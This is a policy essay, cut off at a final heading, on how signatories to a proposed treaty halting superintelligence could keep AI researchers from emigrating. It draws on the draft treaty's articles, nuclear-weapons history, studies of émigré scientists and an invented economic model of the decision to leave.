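# Keeping AI Researchers at Home Under an International Agreement to Halt Superintelligence

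## The agreement and the researchers it would affect

Some AI researchers and policy writers have proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Member states would stop the largest training runs, put their AI chips under inspection and forbid certain kinds of AI and chip research. The research ban creates a problem because researchers whose work is banned at home can take their skills to a state that has not joined. They would also take tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and that moves mainly with them because it is hard to write down.

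Governments have several ways to keep such people. Governments can pay researchers to stay in permitted work (a retention payment). They can keep AI chips, chip-making equipment and rented computing power from states outside the agreement, so that a researcher who leaves has little to work with (compute denial). They can require researchers to get permission to leave the country, and can refuse it (an exit control). They can also look for prohibited research done in secret (covert work), whether at home, abroad or remotely for a foreign employer, and punish the people they catch doing it.

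*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a possible treaty in fifteen articles with commentary. It was written by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The agreement would begin with the United States and China, which would form its Executive Council, and then take in as many other states as possible. States that join are signatories, and the rest are non-signatories. A non-signatory becomes a host state once a researcher moves there or goes to work for it. No government has adopted the draft, and people disagree about whether a halt is wise. The team concedes that the political will does not yet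 exist. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language digest of May 2026, includes the response that many policies lack political will until support appears quite suddenly.

### Why a halt would restrict research

AI systems become more capable mainly because developers train them with more computing power and researchers find better algorithms. The draft agreement limits the computing power used for training, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer). It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Chip clusters with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s must be kept in monitored facilities.

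A cap of this kind works only while a given amount of computing yields roughly the same capability, and so far it has yielded more every year. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that the operations needed for a fixed level of capability fall threefold a year. The ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP is 100 times the 10^22 FLOP of an unrestricted run, and at that rate progress would close the gap in about 4.2 years. By then the owner of sixteen H100s, a cluster small enough to escape monitoring, could reach in about a week the capability that today takes a run at the ban's threshold. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor and think nobody should. The gap may close even sooner, since MIRI announced an analysis in December 2025 in which catch-up algorithmic progress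 might be much faster than many had expected.

Progress also comes in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A jump like that might give inspectors little warning. Scher and colleagues also worry that approaches to AI other than deep learning might need far less computing power. A treaty that policed only chips would not stop work on such approaches.

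All three of these risks come from what researchers know and can find out, so emigration matters to the plan. In 2025 the team guessed that if the United States and China halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Experienced emigrants could plausibly shorten that. A few weeks after the draft appeared, MIRI argued in a post titled *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that if even a few frontier researchers relocated, programmes in non-signatories would gain out of proportion to the number of people. MIRI also granted that algorithmic work abroad could in the extreme cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, though a state short of computing power would need many years to do this. The post gives no calculation for the "many years",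 but the estimate matters because, if it is right, a researcher who leaves is a slow problem as long as the chips stay behind.

### Who does restricted research

Article VIII defines restricted research as work that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification. It names four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, where they would greatly raise capability or greatly cut the computing power needed;
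- methods for training across scattered sites, or for slipping under the FLOP limits;
- advances in making AI-relevant chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for particular tasks, stays legal if it does not advance general capability. The Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's technical staff, classifies restricted research as either prohibited or controlled, and controlled research may continue under monitoring.

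Scher and colleagues want the restriction to be as narrow as possible, but still expect it to be "somewhat broad within AI." The clause on training methods covers only significant improvements, but the two chip clauses have no such qualifier, so they cover even an engineer who makes an AI chip slightly more efficient. The boundary can also change. If delay would be a security risk, the head of the technical body can redraw it immediately for thirty days, after which the change lapses unless the Executive Council approves it. The commentary also leaves room to add brain-inspired AI, genetic algorithms and other fields later. A researcher deciding whether to stay would have to consider that a project permitted today could be prohibited next month.

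How many people this touches depends on where one draws the circle, and the commentary on Article IX draws several.

| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Probably hundreds | Common belief, with one executive's figure of "sub-150" |
| Technical staff of top AI companies | About 5,000 | 2,708 names on six models' credit lists, raised to allow for other companies |
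| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | No derivation |
| Employees of the main chip companies | About 1 million | 896,000 employees at ten firms, rounded up |

The 2,708 names are those that developers credited on GPT-5 (470), Gemini 1.5 (1,135), Llama 3 (559), DeepSeek-V3 (199), Qwen3 (177) and Kimi K2 (168). Anthropic and xAI publish no comparable lists, and Scher and colleagues used their judgement to raise the figure to "on the order of 5,000". Credit lists are also imprecise, because they omit colleagues who worked on other models and include people who contributed little. The estimate of hundreds is even weaker. Its only named source is David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who was in effect asked how many people he would trust to build a frontier model with an enormous budget. His answer reflects whom he trusts, and others who have never had such a budget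 might also be able to build one.

The chip figure, by contrast, is too high because it counts every employee. Samsung (263,000) and Huawei (208,000) account for more than half of it, and both firms make many products besides AI chips. The team thinks there may be only a few thousand crucial chip researchers. It suggests watching the companies instead of the individuals, reasoning that a small group of defectors could not build a chip factory.

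These differences matter for policy because a government could plausibly keep in touch with 5,000 people, or interview several hundred of them every year, but could do neither with a million. The small numbers, however, count only people with experience. The same commentary puts the number of people with basic technical knowledge of AI in the millions or tens of millions, so a host state would have plenty of beginners to train but would lack people who had already built a frontier system.

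### What signatories would have to do

Article VIII, paragraph 4, forbids signatories to "assist, encourage, or share" prohibited research, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing or supplying chips. Article IX requires every signatory to create or empower an agency that keeps up relations with researchers in neighbouring fields, penalises restricted research, and gives people a secure place to report accidental prohibited discoveries. The article requires only that the penalties be proportionate and deter. In the commentary, Scher and colleagues point to the fines and prison terms in the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and a footnote raises the possibility of treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

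The technical body may add international measures to these national ones. It may arrange for American and Chinese officials to interview people who once did restricted research or now work close to it, with the home state observing. It may also monitor these people's employment and place auditors inside high-risk organisations such as former AI laboratories. All three measures are optional, since the article lists them as things the mechanisms "could include". On employment monitoring, the commentary cites the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work.

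Under Article X, anyone who reports a violation in good faith, including a researcher, is protected from dismissal, prosecution, visa cancellation, imprisonment and "restriction of movement", and a non-disclosure agreement cannot bar them from reporting. Signatories must offer these people and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, supply safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate their transit.

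Article XII applies when a state or other actor, inside the agreement or outside it, is credibly moving toward superintelligence. Signatories are to try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. As a last resort, they may take "protective actions", which are cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, or strikes on hardware and facilities. These actions target equipment and places. The article has no measure aimed at the researchers themselves, except possibly the visa bans, and it does not specify whose visas signatories would refuse.

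### The missing ban on emigration

None of these four articles, or the other eleven, forbids a researcher to emigrate. Articles I to VII cover the treaty's purpose, definitions, institutions, training limits and chips; Article XI covers disputes between signatories; and Articles XIII to XV cover the testing of models, amendment and withdrawal. Article X comes closest to controlling movement, by allowing officials to search people leaving a suspected site during the 24 hours before an inspection.

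Article X would make exit controls difficult even for a signatory that wanted them. A blanket ban on departures would restrict the movement of informers, which the treaty forbids. An exemption for informers would force them to identify themselves to the government they were reporting. A state could perhaps route exemption requests through the treaty's confidential channels, but the draft has no procedure for this.

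The agreement leaves another gap when a state withdraws. Article XV requires a departing state to give twelve months' notice and, in that time, to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. The article has no clause on the state's researchers, who would then be living in a non-signatory state even if they had not moved.

### Duties on states and duties on persons

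The MIRI team's post on non-signatories goes further than the treaty text. It describes the duty not to assist as one of several obligations that "travel with people and organizations", and cites paragraph 4 of Article VIII as making it unlawful for signatories "and their persons" to enable banned research anywhere. But paragraph 4 names only "Parties to the Agreement", which are states. The rest of the draft fits this narrower reading. Article VIII obliges a signatory to stop prohibited research by entities "within its jurisdiction", and the penalties in Article IX are for "domestic researchers and organizations". Someone who has settled abroad is not obviously in either category. A state can legislate for what its citizens do in other countries, but each signatory would have to pass such a law for the duty to follow its citizens abroad. The draft does not clearly require one, and it has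 no clause on extradition.

Perhaps one should not lean too hard on single words. A companion version of the treaty, If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, shares much of the wording, and its writers describe themselves as neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. Still, the post shows what the team thinks a finished agreement would need. Against talent flight it proposes:

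- a duty not to assist banned research that follows people and organisations wherever they go;
- a risk of arrest for those who do dangerous research, even after they move to a non-signatory;
- discouragement of travel to "rogue states" by researchers with sensitive industry knowledge, as the American government already does for staff of important research offices;
- interviews and embedded auditors, to deter secret relocation;
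- protection and asylum for people who expose violations;
- funded places in safer research for former AI developers, which would also raise the price that a rogue state must pay to hire them.

Only the interviews, the auditors and the protection of informers have a clear basis in the articles. The articles don't mention the travel advice or the funded places, although the commentary on Article IX recommends incentives alongside penalties. The threat of arrest depends on national laws that nobody has written, and on the researcher later entering a country willing to make the arrest. MIRI relies most on denying chips to non-signatories, which backs up all six measures. It argues that many of the problems non-signatories pose are "moot if they simply don't have the chips".

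### Three ways for expertise to leave

The simplest way around the agreement is for a researcher to resign, emigrate and take a job in the host state. The home state's duty to prevent prohibited research within its jurisdiction then no longer clearly covers the researcher's work, and the host state never accepted such a duty. Monitoring employment might reveal that a researcher had disappeared, but it could not bring them back.

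Exit controls would not stop researchers from working remotely for a company abroad. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in a second, who operates chips in a third. They wrote paragraph 4 broadly so that each state would be responsible for its own part. This works well if all three states have signed. If only the employee's state has signed, it must detect the arrangement alone, and the evidence may be only some code and a few video calls. But the employee remains within reach of that state's police, so the state can punish the employee far more easily than it could an emigrant.

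A signatory might also cheat by sending its own staff abroad. It could close its laboratories at home, pass every inspection, and secretly post the researchers to a non-signatory willing to host them. MIRI counts this "offshoring" among the dangers that non-signatories create, because the mere suspicion of it would weaken trust between signatories. Exit permits and domestic penalties would not prevent it, since the government that issues the permits and prosecutes offenders would be running the project. Other states' intelligence services and informers among the staff would have to detect it. Article X encourages but does not require signatories to cooperate in looking for dangerous work in non-signatories.

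## What emigrant experts add to another country's programme

How well a signatory must hold on to its researchers depends on how much harm each departure does. If one experienced person could give a host state most of what a leading laboratory knows, retention would have to be almost perfect. If emigrants help only a host state that already has teams, equipment and money, the halt could survive some departures. The history of nuclear weapons offers useful evidence because governments guarded the methods closely, several states tried to copy them, and historians know fairly well what some of those states received from abroad. Economists have also measured how the arrival of large groups of foreign scientists affected American science.

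### Tacit knowledge in bomb design

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that bomb design depends heavily on tacit knowledge. They contrast this with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and can therefore store and copy (definition quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). Their study, a version of which is also a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, draws on the history of the first American bomb, interviews with American weapons designers and the record of other states' programmes.

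The physicists who started the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos expected an easy job. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, guessed that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. By April 1943 the physicists understood the basic idea of the bomb well enough for Robert Serber to explain it to new recruits in five lectures. But by 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but much of it came from practical problems the physicists had underestimated, such as casting high explosive without cracks or bubbles, making crucibles that could hold molten plutonium, and firing many detonators at virtually the same instant.

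Forty years later, designers had computer programs of up to a million lines but still could not work from the programs alone. They told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a prediction within 25 per cent of a bomb's measured yield counted as pretty good. Experienced designers knew which parts of a program to trust and which small changes would matter, and they passed this judgement on by working beside younger colleagues. One designer tried to write it all down in a classified textbook and gave up. A new designer with a background in the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another put the figure nearer seventy.

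These people had reasons to stress how irreplaceable they were. Many opposed a ban on nuclear tests and used the need for judgement as one argument against it. They had also spent their careers on compact, finely tuned weapons, and the physics of a cruder bomb tolerates more error. MacKenzie concedes both points, but replies that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a test ban did not deny the role of judgement either, and that the computer specialists did not claim programs were enough, even though they had the most to gain from saying so.

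### What other states gained from documents and people

If explicit knowledge were enough, a state with a good description of a working bomb and the material to fill it could build one quickly. Several states were close to this position, and the table gives MacKenzie's approximate dates for five programmes.

| Programme | Help from people who had designed a bomb | Start of programme | First test |
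|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 1942 | 1945 |
| Soviet Union | A detailed diagram and description, but no staff | 1945 | 1949 |
| United Kingdom | More than twenty staff who had worked at Los Alamos | 1947 | 1952 |
| France | None known | 1955 | 1960 |
| China | Very little | About 1955 | 1964 |

The Soviet material came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British mission at Los Alamos who had worked on the core of the plutonium bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, decided that copying the American bomb was safer than finishing his own design. Even with Stalin's full support, the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Khariton later said that his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Fuchs's papers did help by giving the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had. But Khariton turned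 out to need many times the 70 people he requested for his first design laboratory, a number that someone had questioned as too high.

Britain had both the bomb's design and people who had worked on it, in most of the divisions of Los Alamos. After the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, the returning staff wrote a manual from memory. They could list the bomb's parts and explain how it worked, but they knew much less about making the parts, because none of them had done every job at Los Alamos. Their knowledge of plutonium metallurgy was "sketchy", and none could make a crucible that could withstand molten plutonium. Early plans for a British atomic research establishment assumed fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together. By 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people outside its industrial workforce, over 1,000 of them on weapons.

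Britain, with more than twenty veterans, took a year longer than the country with none. This does not mean the veterans were useless. Britain spent less on making plutonium, other government bodies were slow to release skilled staff, and the team changed the design because it thought the American method of loading the bomb unsafe. The dates in the table also include the time each state needed to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, and MacKenzie warns against using them to judge how hard the design work was. It is safer to conclude that even with these veterans, several of whom had played central roles, Britain had to build a large organisation and solve most of the practical problems again.

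An American case suggests that documents are of limited use without experience. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore. Staff with the right clearances could read everything that Los Alamos had written, but few of them had designed a bomb, and bad relations between the laboratories made it hard to work together in person. Livermore's first two bombs, tested in 1953, failed so badly that one left its test tower standing. The laboratory had no successful test until March 1955. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Livermore chose an untried core material instead of copying Los Alamos.

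People can recreate tacit knowledge if they have enough time and support, which limits its importance. As far as anyone outside the programmes knows, the first test in every other country worked, even where the designers had never met anyone from an earlier programme. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, likewise concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but that this lack will probably not stop a determined state. He calls it a "show slower". A delay of some years is still valuable to an agreement meant to gain time, but the delay will be shorter if people with the skill arrive.

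### When a single expert makes a difference

At Los Alamos, one visitor seems to have made a large difference. In 1944 the laboratory had to abandon its first design for a plutonium bomb and turn to implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. Implosion is a problem in the physics of fluids. Few of the nuclear physicists knew the subject well, and their first efforts were too mathematical to be of much use. According to the account that MacKenzie cites, most of the simple physical insights came from discussions with Geoffrey Taylor, a very experienced specialist in fluid dynamics who arrived with the British delegation. Taylor had a skill that the laboratory needed and lacked, and thousands of other people were there to use what he told them.

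Dennis gives a smaller example from the 1930s. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley had published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but other laboratories often could not build one without someone who had already done so. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he hired a Berkeley graduate. Tuve was an outstanding experimenter with a laboratory and funds, so the graduate had to supply only the experience of building a cyclotron.

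Pakistan's bomb programme seems to have gained more from a person with experience than from drawings alone. Dennis writes that, if press reports are right, Pakistan acquired its knowledge of uranium enrichment through A. Q. Khan's work at URENCO, a European enrichment company. China is also said to have given Pakistan the blueprints of a bomb in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two. Dennis thinks the Chinese gift hardly speeded Pakistan up, since its engineers still had to learn how to build a bomb from the drawings. MacKenzie cites an American account that they needed several years to master implosion even with a proven design. Neither author estimates how many years Khan saved, however, and he worked for a state that had made the bomb a national project.

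Khan later offered Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it, and notes that the country often bought advanced weapons its own forces could not operate. Even if the equipment had arrived and worked, Libya would still have depended on its supplier for every skill needed to assemble a bomb. Iran, by contrast, appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers one narrow skill, how to make fast-acting detonators. Iran already had a programme and engineers who could learn from him, although Dennis adds that it could not know whether the result worked without a test.

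In the cases that went well, the host already had a functioning organisation but lacked specific know-how, which the newcomer had gained by doing the work himself. He also had equipment and colleagues skilled enough to learn from him. The British veterans met most of these conditions but still fell short because they had gaps in their experience of the hardest parts of the work. Libya appears to have met almost none of them. A signatory worried about a particular emigrant would therefore need to know what the host state lacks, and the emigrant's fame is a poor guide to that.

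### Émigré chemists and American patents

Weapons cases are few and each has its own complications, but economists have studied many more cases in open science. For *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) studied the chemists whom the Nazi government drove out of German and Austrian universities. They started with all 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at those universities. The authorities dismissed 93 of them, most of them Jewish, between 1933 and 1941, and 26 of the 93 later worked in the United States.

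Moser and colleagues tested whether American inventors became more productive in the fields where these émigrés worked, using the US patent office's classes of inventions as fields. Of the 166 classes with at least one patent by a German or Austrian academic chemist, 60 included a patent by an émigré to the United States, and the other 106 served as a comparison. The researchers counted patents by American inventors from 1920 to 1970, leaving out the émigrés' own. The yearly average per class rose from 149 patents before 1933 to 287 afterwards in the émigré classes, but only from 218 to 249 in the comparison classes.

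Their regression estimates how many more patents an émigré class had per year after 1933, allowing for differences between classes and between years. With controls for foreign patenting, the age of each technology and agreements between firms to pool patents, the estimate is 75.4 additional patents per class per year, an increase of 31 per cent relative to the comparison classes' average of 240.9.

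The émigrés might have moved into fields where Americans were about to do well anyway. To deal with this, Moser and colleagues predicted where the émigrés would work from the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, since nobody had chosen those fields with American prospects in mind. The estimated increase then rises to 71 per cent, possibly because prejudice kept émigrés out of the most promising American fields. The result is less secure when the calculation includes a separate long-term trend for each patent class, because many of the single-year estimates are then no longer statistically significant.

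One cannot credit the 31 per cent rise to the 26 professors alone, because they were part of a much larger migration. Moser and colleagues traced another 34 chemists in the same fields, with an average age of about 30, who moved to the United States without having held a university post. The effect was also larger in fields that received more émigré work. Patent classes with three or more émigré patents gained about 130 American patents a year, while those with a single émigré patent gained about 17, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

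The gain came from people who were new to these fields, while American inventors already active in them did not become more productive. About three-quarters of the additional entrants had never patented in any of the 166 classes. The pattern was similar among the 47 Americans who shared a patent with an émigré. As a group, they had 8 patents before 1933 and 568 after it. Their patenting rose mainly after 1940, and the overall effect was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, more than twenty years after the first dismissals.

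### Soviet mathematicians and a fixed number of jobs

The arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the 1990s had a very different result. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, used a record of every mathematics paper published over about seventy years. Soviet mathematicians had worked in near isolation and had specialised differently from Americans. In the late 1980s they published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. So when the Soviet Union collapsed, some American fields received many new people and theorems while others received hardly any, which let Borjas and Doran compare the two groups. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated. About 30 per cent of them settled in the United States, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the paper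 (2012).

American mathematicians whose work overlapped most with Soviet mathematics became less productive. They were less likely to write a paper of the highest importance and more likely to move to a weaker university or stop publishing. The émigrés' students did better than other students at the same universities, but students whose American advisers worked in Soviet-style fields lost more than the émigrés' students gained. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the American losses, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output had grown much.

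They attribute this to limits on jobs and attention. A mathematics department that hires a brilliant foreigner has one fewer post for others, and journals have limited pages. The chemists faced fewer such limits because firms could hire more people and the patent office had no quota. Patents and papers measure different things, so the comparison is imperfect, but both studies found that established local researchers gained nothing from the newcomers and that any benefit came through newer people.

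For a host state trying to develop AI, computing power is probably the equivalent of the fixed number of university posts. If the state has few chips, each experiment an emigrant runs displaces a local researcher's, and the state gains only the difference in quality between the two. That difference could still be large. If the state has chips to spare and many trained beginners, its position is closer to that of American chemistry, and a few good teachers could eventually produce a research community. An agreement meant to last for decades would have to account for that slower danger, even if the emigrants produced little in their first years.

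### What an AI researcher would carry abroad

An AI researcher who leaves would take both explicit secrets and judgement gained through practice. Scher (2026) observes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure. Someone who knows that a certain change to a training method works can pass it on in one conversation. Retention offers limited protection against that kind of loss, because it takes only one emigrant, or one indiscreet employee who never leaves home.

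Such secrets lose their value quickly while research is open and fast. Scher suggests that if the leading groups kept their methods secret, outsiders would have to rely on what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind. In 2025, Scher and colleagues similarly guessed that a Chinese company would need around six months to catch up with a paused United States. Both are informal estimates for a world in which researchers everywhere keep working and publishing, and the draft agreement would forbid signatories to do either with prohibited research. After a halt, an unpublished method could keep its value for years, until someone abroad rediscovered it or an emigrant brought it.

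Judgement is harder to transfer. Scher cites practitioners who say that many ideas that do well in small experiments work poorly in large ones. A researcher who has seen dozens of ideas fail at full scale will probably waste fewer expensive runs than a talented beginner. This looks much like what the bomb designers described. Scher considers the skills needed to advance the frontier rare, but he does not measure how much of a leading laboratory's advantage comes from them.

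This advantage may well be smaller and shorter-lived in AI than it was in weapons design, for two reasons. First, tools can replace skill. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA, which at first worked in a laboratory only if a technician there had what people called "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine for it. Published training code and downloadable models have probably done something similar for parts of AI. Second, practice is easier to get. Bomb designers learned from rare and expensive tests, whereas an AI researcher with enough chips can run a small experiment and see the result soon afterwards. A host state could therefore train its own people faster than a nuclear programme could, but only if it had chips.

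MacKenzie infers from the history of the hydrogen bomb that tacit knowledge may matter more for a state's first nuclear weapon than for later steps. Four countries besides the United States are known to have moved from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, and three did so faster than the United States. If AI is similar, emigrants would help most in a state that has never trained a large model but has the means to try. A state with an experienced laboratory would gain less from each arrival, though it could put them to work at once.

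If signatories kept 99 per cent of the estimated 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, 50 would still leave. That is as many people as the United States had good bomb designers in the late 1980s, by the lower of the two counts, and about twice the size of the British mission at Los Alamos. If all 50 joined one well-equipped laboratory, their skills would probably cover most of what it needed, but if they scattered over ten countries, five to each, most would be lone specialists whose new colleagues lacked the other skills required. A government would therefore do better to watch for whole teams leaving together, and for several people joining the same employer, than to aim for a retention percentage. MIRI's claim that a few frontier researchers would help a non-signatory out of proportion to their number is plausible for a host that is nearly ready, but much less so for one starting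 from nothing.

Emigrants should also become less valuable over time. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if bomb design ceased and no new generation learned it from the old, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and building them again would resemble inventing them again. A halt on AI research would similarly erode the skills of the most experienced researchers, who would no longer practise them, so retention would matter most in the first years. The effect would be partial, because code and papers would preserve some of the knowledge and permitted work on existing models would maintain some of the skills.

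### Once AI systems do the research

Everything so far assumes that people do the research, but AI companies are trying to automate it. Scher expects the balance between human and machine labour to shift substantially within the next several years. He thinks that by the time an agreement took effect, AI systems would probably be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it. In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033.

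Scher argues that most AI research needs both human experts and computing power until AI systems become good enough at it, and that after that point "only compute is needed". If he is right, a host state with chips would by then have no reason to recruit anyone, and signatories would gain little by paying researchers to stay at home. He adds in the same paper that a state that wanted to automate prohibited research would also need the weights of a capable model, the numbers produced by training that make the model work, to replace the human experts.

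Emigrant experts might become more valuable before they become less so. While AI systems can write code and run experiments but still need someone to choose the direction, one experienced researcher can direct work that once took a team. The British veterans failed partly because each knew only part of the job, and working out the rest took a large staff. An emigrant with capable AI systems might fill many such gaps alone. Nobody in the historical cases had comparable tools, so those cases may understate how much one emigrant could contribute in this period.

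The draft agreement is meant to take effect before AI can automate its own development. If it did, and no system with that ability escaped, human researchers would remain scarce in the host states and keeping them at home would still be worthwhile. If it came later, signatories would have to guard model weights as closely as chips. Scher doubts that AI companies' security could withstand a well-resourced state, and an employee with access could in principle take a copy when leaving. To keep signatories from building such systems, he suggests limiting computer code to perhaps 5 per cent of training data and capping models' scores on tests of AI research, but he concedes that testers cannot yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do. AI systems can also be copied, and they are harder to find than researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. However,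 monitoring them raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

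## How a researcher decides whether to leave

A government that wants to keep its researchers has to influence a decision they make for themselves. For a researcher under the agreement, leaving would be a migration and possibly also a crime, and economists have a standard model of each. Borjas (1987), in *Self-Selection and the Earnings of Immigrants*, assumed that people compare their income at home with what they could earn abroad, and move if the difference exceeds the cost of moving. That cost is "both monetary and psychic", so it includes leaving friends and a familiar language as well as paying for the move. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, applied similar reasoning to offenders, who break the law in his model when they expect to gain more from the offence than from other uses of their time, after allowing for the chance and severity of punishment.

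The two accounts combine into a simple rule. A researcher leaves if

W_a + R_a − M − pS > W_h + R_h

where the subscript a means abroad and h means home, and

- W is pay;
- R is the value the researcher puts on the research he or she could do there;
- M is the cost of moving;
- p is the chance that the home state catches and punishes the researcher;
- S is the penalty, converted into money.

Neither economist has a separate term for research, but Becker counts psychic income along with money, and R is income of that kind. He calculates the cost of a prison sentence by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value the prisoner places on lost freedom. The same sentence therefore costs a highly paid researcher more than it costs most people. For someone who has already settled in a host state, p depends on capture as well as discovery, so it could be close to zero.

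Multiplying p by S assumes that people are indifferent between losing $1 million for certain and running a one-in-ten risk of losing $10 million. Becker's full model also covers people who like or dislike risk. A researcher who dislikes risk would find the threat worse than a certain loss of pS, and one who likes risk would find it milder.

### An invented example

In this invented example, all amounts are in millions of dollars and cover the same period. A researcher earns 1 at home and values the permitted research there at 0.5. A host state offers pay of 3 and research that the researcher values at 1. Moving costs 0.5, and leaving carries a 0.1 chance of a penalty of 10, which is an expected penalty of 1. Leaving is worth 3 + 1 − 0.5 − 1 = 2.5 and staying is worth 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the researcher leaves. A government can close the gap of 1 by changing any of the seven terms.

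| Measure | Term it changes | Value in the example | Value that makes the researcher indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention payment | W_h | 1 | 2 |
| Better permitted research | R_h | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Compute denial | R_a | 1 | 0 |
| Economic pressure on the host state | W_a | 3 | 2 |
| Exit control | M | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Detection | p | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Heavier penalty | S | 10 | 20 |

Raising home pay by more than 1 keeps the researcher at home, as does raising the chance of punishment to 0.25, which cuts the value of leaving to 1. Compute denial alone produces only a tie between staying and leaving, even if it makes the research abroad worthless, because the researcher still collects the foreign salary. In practice, a host state would probably stop paying $3 million to someone with no chips to work with, so compute denial should also lower W_a.

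Several small changes can together make staying worth more than leaving. If the government raises home pay by 0.4, chip controls cut R_a to 0.7 and better detection raises p to 0.14, leaving is worth 1.8 and staying 1.9. Detection and penalties, however, multiply each other. Doubling p from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the value of leaving by 1 when the penalty is 10, but by only 0.1 when the penalty is 1. A signatory that improves its detection without passing a serious law therefore gains little, as does one that passes a serious law without improving its detection.

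The rule also covers covert remote work for the foreign employer. A researcher who gives up a permitted job to do this work from home saves the cost of moving, so p must exceed 0.25 to deter the switch. One who secretly does both jobs gives up nothing at home, so p must exceed 0.4.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose that 150 technical staff from the top AI companies, about the number David Luan gave, could start a frontier project abroad. Those companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, so 150 is 3 per cent of the pool, and the signatories would have to keep more than 97 per cent for as long as the agreement lasts. Over ten years, 150 departures average 15 a year, or 0.3 per cent of the pool.

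Keeping departures low takes much more than persuading the typical researcher to stay. Suppose the net gain from leaving varies across the 5,000 researchers along a bell curve, with the researcher in the example at its centre. If the government raised everyone's home pay by $1 million, this researcher would be indifferent and half the pool would still gain by leaving. To hold departures to 3 per cent, the government would have to make the average researcher prefer home by 1.88 standard deviations. With an invented standard deviation of $1 million, it would have to make staying worth almost $2.9 million more to each researcher, nearly three times the amount that makes the average researcher indifferent.

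Researchers who left would also differ from those who stayed. Borjas showed that the difference depends on how widely earnings vary in each country and on whether the same skills pay in both. If earnings vary more abroad than at home, emigrants do better there than their average compatriot would have done. A halt would probably widen the variation abroad relative to home. Permitted work might pay a brilliant designer of training methods little more than a competent one, while a host state trying to build a frontier model would pay the brilliant one much more.

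The emigrants will also have been among the best at home if permitted work and frontier work reward the same skills. If the two reward different skills, the emigrants may look mediocre at home and excel abroad. Borjas calls this second pattern "refugee sorting" and thinks it likely after a Communist takeover, when people who cannot fit the new system leave and do well in a market economy. An official who judged the risk by researchers' standing in permitted work could overlook these people. *Self-Selection and Internal Migration in the United States* used surveys of young people and found evidence for the general pattern, in that those whose skills were most mismatched with the rewards in their state were the most likely to leave it.

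Borjas's equations imply that, where earnings vary more abroad, raising home pay or the cost of moving reduces the number of emigrants but raises their average earning power in the destination, because the people persuaded to stay are mostly those with less to gain from leaving. The policy still helps, since it doesn't cause anyone to leave who would otherwise have stayed, but the fall in departures would overstate the benefit. If 150 people in the pool were critical to frontier work and 3 per cent of the pool left at random, the host states would get four or five of the 150. If the critical people were also the keenest to go, the same 3 per cent could include most of them.

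### What researchers say would move them

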